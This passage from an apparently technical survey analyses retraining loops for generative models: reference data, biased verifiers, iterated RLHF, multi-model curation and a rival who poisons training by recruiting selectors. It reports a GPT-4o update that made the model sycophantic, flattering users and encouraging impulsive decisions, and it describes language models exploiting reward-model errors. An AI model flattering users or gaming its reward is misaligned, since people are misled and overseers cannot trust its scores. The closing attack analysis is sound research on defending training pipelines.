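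At τ = 5, the condition requires the synthetic share η to be below about 10^−10, so a training set of 5,000 images could not include even one generated image. The experiments used synthetic shares of 0.1 and more, and the designed reference data described below used 0.67. As with fixed tastes, the condition never allows η above one sixth, so the theorem cannot cover a share of 0.67 at any τ. At η = 0.1, the condition holds only for τ below about 0.15. Users then give their favourite output at most 1.35 times the weight of their least favourite, compared with about 148 times in the experiments.

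Mixing in reference data can therefore explain the stability in the experiments. At η = 0.1, the runs that started with a preference for aeroplanes and for cats both stayed close to equal class shares. Reference data with equal class shares made up 90% of each training set. With perfect training, that proportion alone keeps every class between 9% and 19%, whatever users prefer, and keeps any two runs within a total variation distance of 0.1. The similar results therefore give little support to the claim of a unique equilibrium.

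At higher synthetic shares, there can be more than one equilibrium. Take τ = 5, η = 0.5, very many candidates, reference data with ten equal classes, and images that each have the features of only one class. Equal class shares are an equilibrium, because users who see all classes equally often come to like them equally. Suppose instead that half the output is aeroplanes and each other class has 5.6%. Users who have adapted to this output give an aeroplane a reward 5 × (0.50 − 0.056) = 2.2 higher than an image of any other class, so it has about 9.2 times the weight in selection. Selection raises the share of aeroplanes from 50% to 90%, and mixing the selected images half and half with reference data containing 10% aeroplanes brings it back to 50%. This is therefore also an equilibrium, and a similar one exists for each of the other nine classes.

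Two communities with different initial tastes could therefore end up with permanently different models, even though they share half of their training data. In this example, the unequal equilibria disappear when the synthetic share falls below about 43%. Enough reference data does give a single outcome, as the theorem states, but the theorem's condition is far stricter than this example requires. In the CIFAR-10 run with η = 0.5, aeroplanes settled at around 50%, although tastes changed too little in 20 rounds to test whether that share would last.

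### Choosing the reference data

The developer can also choose what the reference data contains. Wei and colleagues looked for the cheapest reference data that would keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% or more of the output. They assumed that reference images of these classes cost 25 to 30 units, those of aeroplanes and automobiles cost 1, and those of the remaining classes cost 11 to 16.

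Their method relies on the floor that reference data gives every output, so the condition for each protected class is

(1 − η) p_ref(class) ≥ 0.08.

For each value of η, finding the reference distribution that minimises the objective under this condition is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The method solves this problem for a range of η values and picks the solution with the lowest objective value. The guarantee doesn't depend on the convergence theorem, since the floor applies in every round.

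The best solution had η = 0.67. Each protected class made up 24.3% of the reference data, and automobiles made up the remaining 2.6%. In a run that started with a preference for aeroplanes, the class shares after 20 rounds were:

| Reference data | Synthetic share η | Cost per round | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal classes | 0.50 | 41,000 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
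| Equal classes | 0.20 | 65,600 | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Designed | 0.67 | 44,043 | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

The design met all four targets at about two thirds of the cost of the equal-class data that also met them. Nearly all of the design's cost is unavoidable under this condition, because supplying 8% of 5,000 training images for each of the four classes costs 44,000 units at any η. The choice of η only changes how many cheap filler images the developer has to buy.

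The drawback is that the other classes (birds, cats, deer and dogs) get no reference data, so nothing stops them from disappearing if users don't select them. The developer has to know in advance which outputs are worth protecting.

The guarantee also fails if the model doesn't reproduce the distribution of its training data. Wei and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 on news articles in four categories, aiming to keep world news at 15% of the output. GPT-2 produced much less world news than its training data contained, so they raised the target in the calculation to 40%. The resulting reference data cost 26,250 units per round, compared with 19,688 for equal categories at the same η of 0.1. World news then made up at least 40% of the training data but only 14% of the model's output.

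## What happens when the selector is biased or makes mistakes?

The formulas for curated loops assume that the reward measures what the selectors want. Developers often use a substitute that is easier to obtain, such as an automatic checker, a learned reward model or users' quick ratings. The loop then favors outputs that the substitute scores highly, even where those scores are wrong. The CIFAR-10 generator that became unbalanced under a classifier's confidence score was a mild case. This section covers unintentional mistakes, not ratings that an attacker corrupts on purpose. The effect of these mistakes depends largely on whether they are random or consistently biased in one direction.

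### How a filter trades variance for bias

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a retraining loop with a verifier, which is a selector that accepts or rejects each output on its own instead of choosing among K candidates. The main theorems are about linear regression, but the proofs reduce the problem to estimating the mean of a bell curve, which is easier to follow.

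Suppose the true mean is μ and the standard deviation is known to be 1. The developer averages n_0 real numbers to get a first estimate m_0, whose expected squared error is 1/n_0. The developer then draws new numbers from a bell curve centred on m_0, and the verifier accepts only those between a and b. The average of the accepted numbers becomes the next estimate, m_1, and the developer discards all the earlier data.

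The filter pulls the estimate towards the middle of the interval, c = (a + b)/2. If m_0 is above c, the verifier cuts off more of the curve's upper end than its lower end, so the accepted numbers average less than m_0. With a large synthetic sample and m_0 fairly close to c,

m_1 − c ≈ ρ(m_0 − c).

Here ρ is the variance of a standard normal distribution after cutting off both tails at the same distance from the mean. It is 0.29 for a cutoff of one standard deviation, 0.77 for two and 0.97 for three.

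This pull has a benefit and a cost. Chance errors in the real sample matter less, because their variance falls from 1/n_0 to about ρ²/n_0. But if the verifier's centre c is a distance d from the true mean, the estimate picks up a bias of (1 − ρ)d. The expected squared error after one round is therefore about

(1 − ρ)²d² + ρ²/n_0.

The round improves the model if this is less than 1/n_0, which happens when d² < (1 + ρ)/((1 − ρ)n_0). A developer with little real data can thus benefit even from a rather biased verifier. For d = 0.2 and an interval of one standard deviation either way, the expected squared errors are:

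| Real numbers | Before the loop | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.029 | 0.034 | 0.040 |
| 30 | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.040 |

With 10 real numbers, the loop's estimate is always better than the original, but it is best after one round. With 30, the first round improves the estimate and the second undoes the gain. With 100, the verifier makes the estimate worse from the first round. The developer can't tell these cases apart from the verifier's acceptance rate, which tends to rise in all three.

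### Where the loop ends up

In the regression version, the model predicts a number y from p features x. The true list of feature weights is θ*, and the verifier has its own list θ_c. It accepts a synthetic example if

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c,

where r sets how lenient it is and σ_c allows for noise. Yi and colleagues choose the synthetic inputs so that each direction in the space of weights behaves like a separate bell-curve problem.

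Their Theorem 3.1 splits the error after one round into noise from the synthetic sample, leftover noise from the real sample, and bias from the verifier. A larger synthetic sample removes only the first of these. So even with a perfect verifier and unlimited synthetic data, the estimate can't reach the truth in one round, because it moves only part of the way towards θ_c.

Theorem 4.1 describes many rounds. Let θ_k be the model's weights after k rounds, σ² the noise variance, and n_j the number of accepted examples per direction in each batch. For some ρ below 1,

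E‖θ_k − θ_c‖² ≤ ρ^{2k} E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖² + pσ² Σ ρ^{2(k−j)−1}/n_j,

where the sum runs over j from 0 to k − 1. The first term is the influence of the starting model, which fades geometrically. The second is sampling noise, which also fades with age but enters afresh in every round. If every batch has the same size n, it stays below pσ²ρ/(n(1 − ρ²)). If the batches grow without limit, it goes to zero and the model converges to θ_c.

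The loop therefore converges to the verifier's belief, and the verifier's leniency affects only how fast it gets there. Without filtering, ρ = 1 and nothing pulls the model back after a random step. An unbiased verifier pulls it back and leads it to the truth, without any real data after the first round.

The filter has to reject errors on both sides. Yi and colleagues prove that if a verifier only rejects numbers that are too large, the mean eventually falls below any level. But this drift soon becomes too slow to notice. In one round, the mean drops by 0.8 standard deviations if it starts at the cut-off, but by only 0.004 if it starts three standard deviations below.

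The theorems also leave out the loss of diversity, which even a verifier with exactly the right centre can cause. They take the noise variance as known, so the developer never refits it, but filtered samples vary less than unfiltered ones. If the developer also refitted the variance, a correctly centred filter that kept only samples within one original standard deviation of the centre would leave 29% of the original variance after one round, 21% after two and 17% after three.

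### Experiments with verifiers

In simulations with eight weights, 100 real examples and 800 synthetic ones, Yi and colleagues found that one round of retraining helped when the verifier's bias was small and hurt when it was large, as the formula predicts. In a 60-round run with a biased verifier and growing batches, the weights converged to θ_c, and they converged faster when the verifier was stricter.

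The next experiment used an image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The verifier was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, using all 60,000 real training images. In each of 40 rounds, the developer kept the 10% of images of each digit that the verifier found most realistic. FID fell quickly and then levelled off, with a best value of 21.2. Without the filter, the images deteriorated badly. Verifiers trained on fewer real images led to an earlier plateau or even to worse images.

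A generator trained directly on the 60,000 digits reached an FID of 17.6. The retraining loop in effect passed on information about those digits through the verifier's yes-or-no answers, but lost some of it. Using the loop makes sense when a developer has access to someone else's verifier but not its training data. When the generator was first trained on all 60,000 images, filtering no longer improved it but still prevented severe collapse.

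The negative ELBO, which is lower when a model gives real images a higher probability, improved for roughly the first 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, even while FID was still improving. It ended at about 111, compared with 92 for the generator trained on all the real digits. Yi and colleagues suspect that the verifier, which favoured clear-looking digits, rejected too many unusual ones.

In a language experiment, SmolLM2-135M, a 135-million-parameter model, wrote summaries of news articles for 15 rounds. The verifier kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written references. Scores on unseen articles rose and then levelled off, while the unfiltered loop stayed around its starting score. This experiment tests a good verifier rather than a biased one, because the verifier had access to the references.

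### Random mistakes and exact checks

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about imperfect verifiers. They consider a single round in which a generator labels examples as one of two classes and gets a fraction p of them wrong. The verifier keeps a correct label with probability u and a wrong one with probability v. The training set then contains correct and wrong labels in the ratio (1 − p)u to pv. With unlimited data, the next model learns whichever kind is more common, so it is perfect if

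p < u/(u + v),

and always wrong if p is above this threshold. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones can cope with a generator that is wrong up to 75% of the time. Without a verifier the threshold is 50%.

In the simple version of this theorem, the verifier judges each example independently and makes mistakes at the same rate for both classes. Even if these mistakes are frequent, they average out in a large enough sample. Yi and colleagues allow mistakes that are biased in one direction, which more data can't correct. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, one verifier was a linear classifier tilted 15 degrees away from the correct one. Training on about 10,000 of the examples it accepted worked better than training on more. The tilt probably explains this, because purely random mistakes would have mattered less as the sample grew.

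They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the eigenvalues of small matrices. Its predictions were within 1% of the correct values for 20% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidate answers, at least one was right 60% of the time, but the candidate it ranked highest was right only 19% of the time, so the model was poor at identifying its own correct answers. Training a new model on answers that an exact verifier had accepted nearly doubled the accuracy.

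Even when the verifier accepted about half of the wrong answers, the retrained model matched the generator. Because the generator was wrong 80% of the time, the formula for two classes would allow the verifier to accept only a quarter of the wrong answers. Wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, so they probably interfere less with learning the right ones than wrong labels do in a two-class problem.

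A more capable model isn't necessarily a better verifier. Feng and colleagues generated news summaries with Llama-2-7B. They then had a fine-tuned Llama-3, which wrote better summaries itself, select the training set by keeping the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability. This worked about as well as random selection. Training on summaries that Llama-2 selected itself worked better, and the resulting model beat the original generator. A verifier has to recognise the generator's particular mistakes, which is a different skill from writing good summaries.

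*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the developer can check synthetic answers perfectly, for example by running a program's tests. The training loop also uses a separate, less reliable labeller, who supplies new answers of which only a fraction β need to be correct.

In each round the model tries every training question k times, and the developer keeps correct answers. Questions that the model never gets right go to the labeller, whose answers enter the training set unchecked. About a fraction β of the unsolved questions gain a correct answer in this way. The next model reproduces some of these answers, the exact check confirms them, and they stay in the training set for good. The unsolved set therefore shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − β per round. Let α be the total weight of the labeller's answers in each round. For a target error ε on the training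 questions, Theorem 6 requires

T ≥ ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

rounds. With β = 0.1 and α = ε = 0.05, this gives 58 rounds. For 7,000 questions, the theorem also asks for 170 attempts at each one in every round.

The assumption about the labeller is stronger than it looks because the fraction β must hold for any set of questions, including the hardest ones left at the end. If only one question remains, a labeller who gets at least 10% of any set right must answer it correctly. Amin and colleagues argue that a labeller with a fixed budget can spend more effort on each question as the set shrinks, which makes the assumption plausible for a while. The theorem also covers only the training questions, not new ones.

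They tested the method for five rounds on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Its accuracy on unseen school mathematics problems changed as follows:

| Training | Accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 21.9% |
| Human-written solutions, one round | 36.9% |
| Unfiltered output | 15.3% |
| Correct answers only | 37.1% |
| Correct answers plus weak labels on random questions | 42.0% |
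| Correct answers plus weak labels on failed questions | 44.6% |

Most of the gain over the unfiltered loop came from the exact check. On Python programming problems, where only 374 were available for training, adding weak labels made no clear difference to accuracy on unseen problems. The labeller in these experiments was another copy of Gemma with a fixed number of attempts. The experimenters also used the known solutions to decide which of the labeller's answers to include, so even the weak labels depended on an exact check.

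The three analyses thus disagree mainly about what kind of selector a developer has:

| Work | Assumption about the selector | Rounds | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | can lean in one direction | many | model converges to the selector's belief |
| Feng and colleagues | mistakes are independent and equally common in both classes | one | perfect below a threshold error rate, always wrong above it |
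| Amin and colleagues | never wrong about synthetic answers | many | correct answers to nearly all training questions |

Mathematics and code come closest to meeting the assumptions of Amin and colleagues. For essays, pictures or advice, there is no exact check, and the selector is likely to be biased.

### Correct answers to the wrong questions

A selector that judges every answer correctly can still leave a model unbalanced if nobody controls which questions are included. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, using language models that wrote their own training questions. A stronger external model, gpt-5-mini, checked the answers. In each round, the researchers added the new questions to the existing data, including the original human-written examples, and fine-tuned the same base model again.

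To see which abilities changed, Luo and colleagues tagged each question with the skills it requires and used the model's right and wrong answers to estimate which skills it had mastered. After training on accumulated synthetic data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had improved at skills it was already good at, such as answering questions about data and money, and had become worse at its weak ones, including algebra and scheduling. The researchers call this a polarization of competence. It probably happens because a model asked to invent questions mostly invents the kind it can already handle.

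Average scores don't show this. Self-Instruct, a standard method for generating questions, raised the same model's average over four benchmarks from 43.5% to 43.9% in five rounds, still below the 44.6% from the human-written data alone.

Luo and colleagues then developed KITE, which prompts the model for questions about its weak skills. It keeps questions on which the model's plausible answers disagree moderately, leaving out those that are too easy or far too hard. KITE raised the average to 45.2%. Without the focus on weak skills, the average was 43.2%, slightly below the starting model. In a nine-round run on a smaller Llama model, scores kept rising, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

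The evidence for polarisation is less firm than the benchmark scores. A language model assigned the skill tags without expert review, and Luo and colleagues treat the mastery estimates as a rough guide. They also didn't remeasure individual skills after applying KITE, so the higher average doesn't show that the weak skills caught up.

Users can cause a similar imbalance by leaving. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies loops in which a deployed model influences the data it later receives. If the model serves one group of users badly, that group sends fewer queries, and the next training set contains less of what the group needs. Suppose a group supplies 20% of queries, and poor service drives away a tenth of its remaining users each round while everyone else stays. After ten rounds, the group's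 share falls to 8%. This can happen even if the selector judges every answer correctly, so stricter checking of answers would not bring these users back.

Overall accuracy may not reveal increasing bias. In the classifier experiments of *Data Feedback Loops*, retraining on later data increased both accuracy and bias.

### When the reward model learns from the model it judges

The verifiers discussed so far keep the same standards throughout retraining. In iterated RLHF, the developer also retrains the reward model on comparisons of the latest outputs. This is meant to correct the reward model's mistakes, but it also lets the language model influence how its later outputs are scored. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses this as a game in which the language model moves first and the reward model responds.

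Suppose the reward model overrates some kind of output. Ordinary training steers the language model towards it, because the training method treats the reward model as fixed. A language model trained with foresight would take into account that producing this output will change the reward model in the next round. Gauthier and colleagues derive the missing term exactly and then simplify it. If U(x) is the true value of output x, the simplified training objective is

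r(x) − γ(r(x) − U(x))‖∇r(x)‖².

The constant γ sets the strength of the correction, and ‖∇r(x)‖² measures how much one training step on x would change its score. The correction lowers the reward for overrated outputs and raises it for underrated ones. Since nobody knows U, the practical version uses the change in the reward model's scores from its last update. If the scores of similar outputs fell, the model was probably overrating them.

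Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for the failure of ordinary training, in which the language model exploits errors in the reward model and retraining on the results reinforces those errors. But their formula implies that retraining on an overrated output with honest labels tends to lower its score, which corrects that error. Collapse seems to happen because the reward model is too simple to be right everywhere, so correcting its scores for some outputs can make its scores for others worse. This fits their small-scale tests, where collapse was most likely when the reward model lacked capacity, and a larger one helped considerably.

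In a simulation with a known true value, ordinary training first approached the best output and then drifted away, while the corrected version, which had access to the true value, reached it. Another experiment used Llama-3.2-1B for 500 rounds, with a second language model in place of human raters. In each round, the trained model wrote eight responses, and the developer trained it on the highest-scoring one.

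A separate model then compared the results on 817 questions that test truthfulness. The version whose correction used the stand-in rater's true preferences won 440 comparisons against ordinary training and lost 256. The practical version won 242, lost 201 and tied 374. This small advantage has a p-value of 0.029 in a one-sided test and about twice that in a two-sided one. These comparisons show that the correction helped, but not whether ordinary training had made the model worse than it was at the start.

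### User ratings in ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

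The ratings behaved like a biased verifier. They were informative, because a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but they could also favour agreeable answers. More ratings would have reduced random noise but not this bias. As in the bell-curve example, the problem was also hard to see in the usual measurements. Offline evaluations looked good, and users in small-scale trials seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks tested specifically for sycophancy.

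This case only partly matches the theory. OpenAI described a single update that combined several reward signals and other changes, while the theory describes a sequence of models, each trained on the previous one's selected output. OpenAI's account therefore can't confirm a prediction about where such a loop converges, or isolate the effect of the ratings. The equations also leave out the remedy OpenAI's staff used, which was to go back to an earlier model after they noticed the problem through something other than the reward signal.

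## What happens when several models train on each other's curated output?

Developers often train models on the output of other developers' models. Stanford researchers, for example, made Alpaca by fine-tuning a language model on instructions and answers that another language model had written. Other developers train image models on captions that language models have rewritten. If people have curated such output, the training data also reflects their preferences.

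Curation raises the average reward when a single model is retrained with one fixed reward, but with two models, adding curated data can lower it. Suppose a company's users like warm-coloured pictures, a rival's users like cool ones, and half of all real photographs are warm. The company takes 60% of its curated pictures from the rival's site, where users pick almost nothing but cool ones, so only 40% of its curated data is warm. If it raises the curated share of its training data from 50% to 60%, the share of warm pictures falls from 45% to 44%. More curated data helps only if the company's own users like it better than the data it replaces.

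This calculation treats the curated pictures as fixed. In a real loop, each model also changes the data that the other one learns from.

### Two models and their data

In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Yang Zhang, Xiukun Wei and Xueru Zhang analyse two models that retrain on three kinds of data: fixed real data, unselected synthetic data, and synthetic data that users selected with the choice rule. Each model has its own mix of the three, its own users' reward, and a cross share, which is the fraction of its synthetic data that comes from the other model. The two models can produce different kinds of output. For example, one could write captions for images while the other generates images for captions.

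If both models update at the same time, each learns from the other's previous version. If they take turns, the second learns from the first's new version. The order doesn't affect the stable points, where neither model changes any more, but it can affect how the models reach them.

Zhang, Wei and Zhang prove that with enough real data in both models, there is exactly one stable point and the models converge to it in either order. The main text states the condition as a real share above a threshold τ, but the proof needs a real share above 1 − τ. This makes τ a ceiling on the synthetic share, and it is at most

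1 / [(k + 1)(L_1/γ_1 + L_2/γ_2 + 2)].

Here γ_i and L_i are lower and upper limits on the curvature of model i's training loss, and k grows at least in proportion to the number of candidates K. Because L_i is never smaller than γ_i, the ceiling is always below one quarter, so each model needs more than 75% real data even in the best case. If a model's output changes by no more than its inputs or parameters do, and users choose among four candidates, the ceiling is below 5%. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

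A second theorem replaces the real share with s_i, a measure of how strongly model i responds to changes in the pair. If the two models move by a total distance of 1, retraining moves model i by at most s_i. If s_1 and s_2 are equal and below one quarter, the theorem guarantees convergence, even if the update order varies between rounds.

### Self-influence and cross-influence

Suppose the developer of model 1 adds curated examples in every round and leaves the amounts of all other data unchanged. Both models then settle at a slightly different stable point. Zhang, Wei and Zhang measure a model's alignment as its average reward on a fixed set of test inputs, according to its own users' preferences. They call the effect of the added examples on model 1's alignment self-influence and the effect on model 2's alignment cross-influence.

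The added data pushes model 1's parameters in some direction v. Model 1 then produces different training data for model 2, which changes and sends different data back. The stable point therefore moves by the original push plus all of these echoes. A matrix S_1 converts the push into the total movement. Self-influence is positive if this movement goes at least partly in the direction g_1, the one that raises model 1's alignment fastest. Theorem 4.5 expresses this as

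d(alignment of model 1)/dh = ⟨g_1, S_1 v⟩ / (1 − h),

d(alignment of model 2)/dh = ⟨g_2, S_2 C v⟩ / (1 − h),

where h is the curated share of model 1's data. The brackets ⟨ ⟩ denote the inner product, which is positive when two directions are less than 90° apart. The matrix C converts the push on model 1 into a push on model 2, and S_2 adds the echoes there.

Curation can backfire because the push itself points the wrong way, as in the example with the rival's cool pictures, or because the echoes reverse a push that points the right way. A corollary guarantees positive self-influence if v is close enough to g_1. How close depends on S_1, but even in the best case the guarantee requires the angle between them to be below 45°.

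The possible damage is also limited. If there is enough real data for retraining to converge, a model's alignment differs from that of a model trained only on real data by at most a constant times the fraction of its training data that is synthetic.

### A worked reversal

Zhang, Wei and Zhang illustrate a reversal through echoes with a text model and an image model, each described by two numbers. Let u be the text model's numbers and z the image model's. Retraining sets

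u = z + h·a and z = W u,

with a = (1, −1) and a matrix W whose rows are (−9/7, 6/7) and (6/7, 3/7). The text model's alignment is the first number in u. If the image model never changed, each unit of curation would raise this number by 1.

But the image model does change. At the stable point both equations hold, so u = (I − W)^(−1) a·h, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse has rows (1, 1.5) and (1.5, 4), which gives

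u = h · (1 − 1.5, 1.5 − 4) = h · (−0.5, −2.5).

The derivative of the text model's alignment is therefore −1/2, even though the push from curation is only 45° from the direction of higher reward.

The derivative of −1/2 is correct for the stable point, but retraining would never reach that point, so the derivative doesn't describe what would happen to these two models. If the models take turns, each round multiplies their deviation from the stable point by the matrix W. One eigenvalue of W is about −1.64, so along one direction every round reverses the deviation and makes it about 1.64 times as large. Ten rounds multiply it by about 140. If both models start at zero, the text model's alignment in the first four rounds is h, −1.1h, 2.0h and −3.5h. With simultaneous updates, the same growth takes twice as many rounds. The example also violates the convergence condition that Theorem 4.5 assumes.

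A reversal can also occur in a stable loop. If we change the eigenvalue from −1.64 to −0.9 and leave the rest of W unchanged, the loop converges but the derivative is still negative, at about −0.32.

This modified example also falls outside the paper's convergence condition. For two models linked in this linear way, the condition keeps echoes too weak to turn the push by 4° or more. Echoes could therefore make curation backfire only if the push was already almost at right angles to g_1. The theorem thus proves convergence mainly in cases where echoes have little effect, while large reversals occur in more strongly linked loops.

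Zhang, Wei and Zhang also simulated a larger version with 24 numbers per model, arranged in 12 pairs. Each round trip of data between the models multiplies each deviation by at most 0.95, so the loop is stable. They kept the curated share at 0.4 and varied the strength of the link. The pushes on both models pointed towards higher reward at every strength, but with a strong link, more curation of the first model lowered the second model's alignment. It raised the first model's own alignment with both a weak link (0.2 on a scale up to 1) and a strong one (0.9). The echoes reversed the contributions of some individual pairs, but the only overall reversal the paper describes is in cross-influence.

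The slopes from Theorem 4.5 matched those calculated directly from the model's equations. This confirms the algebra, but it can't show how large the effect is in neural networks.

### Warm and cool images

In the experiment with image generators, Zhang, Wei and Zhang first trained two diffusion models on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. One model's reward favoured strong reds, oranges and yellows, and the other's favoured cyans and blues. Both rewards included a small penalty for departing from the average colours of real photographs.

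In every round, each model trained on 8,000 images, half of them real and half curated. In a second version of each run, the warm model received 2,000 extra curated images per round, which raised its curated share from 0.5 to 0.6. The comparison used the models after 54 rounds, when their rewards had stopped changing much.

The team tried six settings, A1 to A6, which differed only in the share of curated images each model took from the other. In A1, the warm model took none of its curated images from the cool model, while the cool model took all of its curated images from the warm one. From A1 to A4, that share rose for the warm model and fell for the cool one. A5 and A6 were controls. Each model took 20–30% of its curated images from the other in A5 and 70–80% in A6.

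Extra curation raised the warm model's alignment in A1, A2, A3 and A5, where at most 30% of its curated images came from the cool model, and lowered it in A4, where that share was higher. The cool model's alignment rose in A4, so extra curation for the warm model's users benefited the cool model's users instead. In A1 the cool model got worse by its own users' standards as more warm images entered its training data. A rival platform that selected images to harm the cool model would be an attacker, though nobody in this experiment was trying to do that.

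The simpler of the two explanations for the reversal in A4 is probably right. The push itself may have pointed away from warm colours, because the 2,000 extra images included the same proportion from the cool model as the rest of the curated data. Pushes and echoes are difficult to calculate for large networks, and the team calculated them only in the 24-number simulation. The experiment therefore shows that more curation can backfire, but not that echoes are the cause.

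The two models also affected each other indirectly. The warm model took 20% of its curated images from the cool model in both A2 and A5, but extra curation helped it more in A2. The cool model depended more on the warm model in A2, so the images it supplied were probably less cool. In A6, extra curation made little difference to either model. Neither could reliably produce images that its own users liked, so the selectors had little to choose between. Colours fluctuated in the early rounds and then settled near those of real photographs.

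A higher reward did not mean better pictures. In A1 and A5, a growing number of images turned into blurry patches of nearly uniform colour with no recognisable subject. The reward encouraged this because a single strong colour scores highly. Zhang, Wei and Zhang present the experiment as a stress test, and because the reward is so artificial, the results give little evidence of how often curation backfires in practice.

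### When the test misses the change

The third experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. One copy learned to summarise long news articles in one sentence, and the other to paraphrase short texts. Zhang, Wei and Zhang used no real data in the loop and set both cross shares to 1, so each copy trained only on data from the other. The summariser therefore trained on short texts and the paraphraser on long articles.

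Each copy's reward on its own task hardly changed, but its scores improved on the other copy's kind of text, still measured with its own reward. The training had changed both models, mostly in how they handled inputs that their usual tests didn't include.

The paper calls this preference domain mismatch. In terms of Theorem 4.5, the parameters may move far in directions that hardly affect alignment on the test inputs. A developer who tests a model only on its intended task could therefore miss a preference it picked up from another model. The experiment did not vary the amount of curation, so it doesn't show whether more curation would have helped or hurt.

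### Who trains on whom

With more than two models, it matters which models train on which others' output, even if nobody selects the outputs. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) draw the models as points, with an arrow from one to another if the second trains on the first one's output. In each round, a model trains only on newly generated data from the sources that point to it. Some sources never change, such as real data or a model trained once on real data and then frozen.

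Wu and colleagues divide each model's error by the error it would have after training on the same amount of real data. They say that a model collapses if this ratio grows without limit.

A retrained model is ungrounded if it receives no data, directly or through other models, from a source that never changes. Wu and colleagues proved that a retrained model collapses if and only if it is ungrounded or receives data, directly or through other models, from an ungrounded model. The result holds for linear regression and, in the limit of large samples, for a wider class of models that includes logistic regression. The proofs require each source or model that supplies data to another model to provide at least some fixed share of that model's training data. For linear regression, the sample size per round must also grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

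A large share of real data does not always prevent collapse. In one example, three models train only on each other's output, and a fourth trains on real data and the output of one of the three. The fourth model collapses even if 99% of its data is real.

A model that takes only part of its data from a collapsing model may itself collapse very slowly. Suppose each model estimates the mean of a bell curve from samples of a fixed size. After 50 rounds, a model that trains only on its own output has 51 times the squared error of one trained on real data. A second model that takes half of its data from the first and the rest from the real world has 13.5 times the squared error. If it takes only 10% from the first model, it has 1.5 times the squared error, because the error it inherits is proportional to the square of that share. Both versions of the second model count as collapsing, but a developer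 might never notice the problem in the 10% version.

Adding one training link between models can change the outcome for a whole network. In another example, model 1 is frozen after training on real data, model 2 learns only from model 1, and three more models learn from others in the network, one of them with fresh real data as well. None of them collapses. But if model 1 is then retrained on model 2's output, the two form a closed loop with no fixed source, and all five models collapse, including the one that receives fresh real data.

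Wu and colleagues simulated both networks for 50 rounds with 1,000 samples per arrow. In the first network, the error ratios stayed below 5. With the extra arrow, they rose roughly linearly, and the largest passed 80. They then trained image generators on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images per arrow. FID relative to training on real data levelled off in the first network and kept rising in the second. The theorems don't cover these generators, so this is some evidence that the pattern holds more widely.

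The condition on arrows does not account for what the selectors prefer. In all six of the warm and cool settings, both models received real photographs in every round, so neither was ungrounded and neither should collapse in the sense of Wu and colleagues. Yet in two of the settings, many images turned into patches of colour because selection favoured them. The two Qwen copies had no real data in their loop, so they were ungrounded, but their rewards on their own tasks stayed almost the same. A fixed selector could keep an ungrounded network from drifting, since Yi and colleagues showed that an unbiased verifier can lead a single model to the truth without fresh real data. To predict what a network of models will do, we would need to know both where its data comes from and what its selectors prefer.

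## What can an attacker who controls part of the selection achieve?

In a network of models, one company's users can unintentionally harm another company's model. Wei and Zhang study a rival who does this deliberately by recruiting people to use the target company's site and choose among its outputs. The recruits see the same candidates as everyone else and can't add pictures, alter files or reach the company's servers, so their choices look like ordinary votes. The company trains on all the selections it collects, and the rival hopes this will move the model away from what honest users want.

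The recruits, or attackers, make a fraction φ of the selections and follow a reward r̃, while honest users follow r. Both φ and r̃ can change from round to round. To learn what honest users like, the rival shows the target's outputs to its own customers and records their preferences. This works only if the two companies' customers have the same tastes, which Wei and Zhang assume.

### How one round changes the average weight

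As before, w(x) = e^r(x) is the selection weight of output x for honest users. Let w̃(x) = e^r̃(x) be its weight for attackers. For very many candidates and no reference data, Lemma 3.1 of Wei and Zhang averages the two groups' selection multipliers:

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · [(1 − φ) w(x)/E[w] + φ w̃(x)/E[w̃]].

The average of w over the model's output measures how well the model suits honest users. To see how one round changes it, we multiply both sides by w(x) and add up over all outputs:

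E_{t+1}[w] = (1 − φ) E[w²]/E[w] + φ E[w·w̃]/E[w̃].

By definition, E[w²] equals Var(w) + E[w]², and E[w·w̃] equals Cov(w, w̃) + E[w]·E[w̃]. The covariance Cov(w, w̃) is positive if the outputs that honest users like also tend to appeal to the attackers, and negative if the two groups tend to disagree. Substituting gives

E_{t+1}[w] − E_t[w] = (1 − φ) Var(w)/E[w] + φ Cov(w, w̃)/E[w̃].

The first term is the gain from honest selections, which is never negative, so the average weight can fall only if the covariance is negative and the second term outweighs the first. People who vote at random give every output the same weight, so their covariance is zero, and they slow the loop without changing where it ends.

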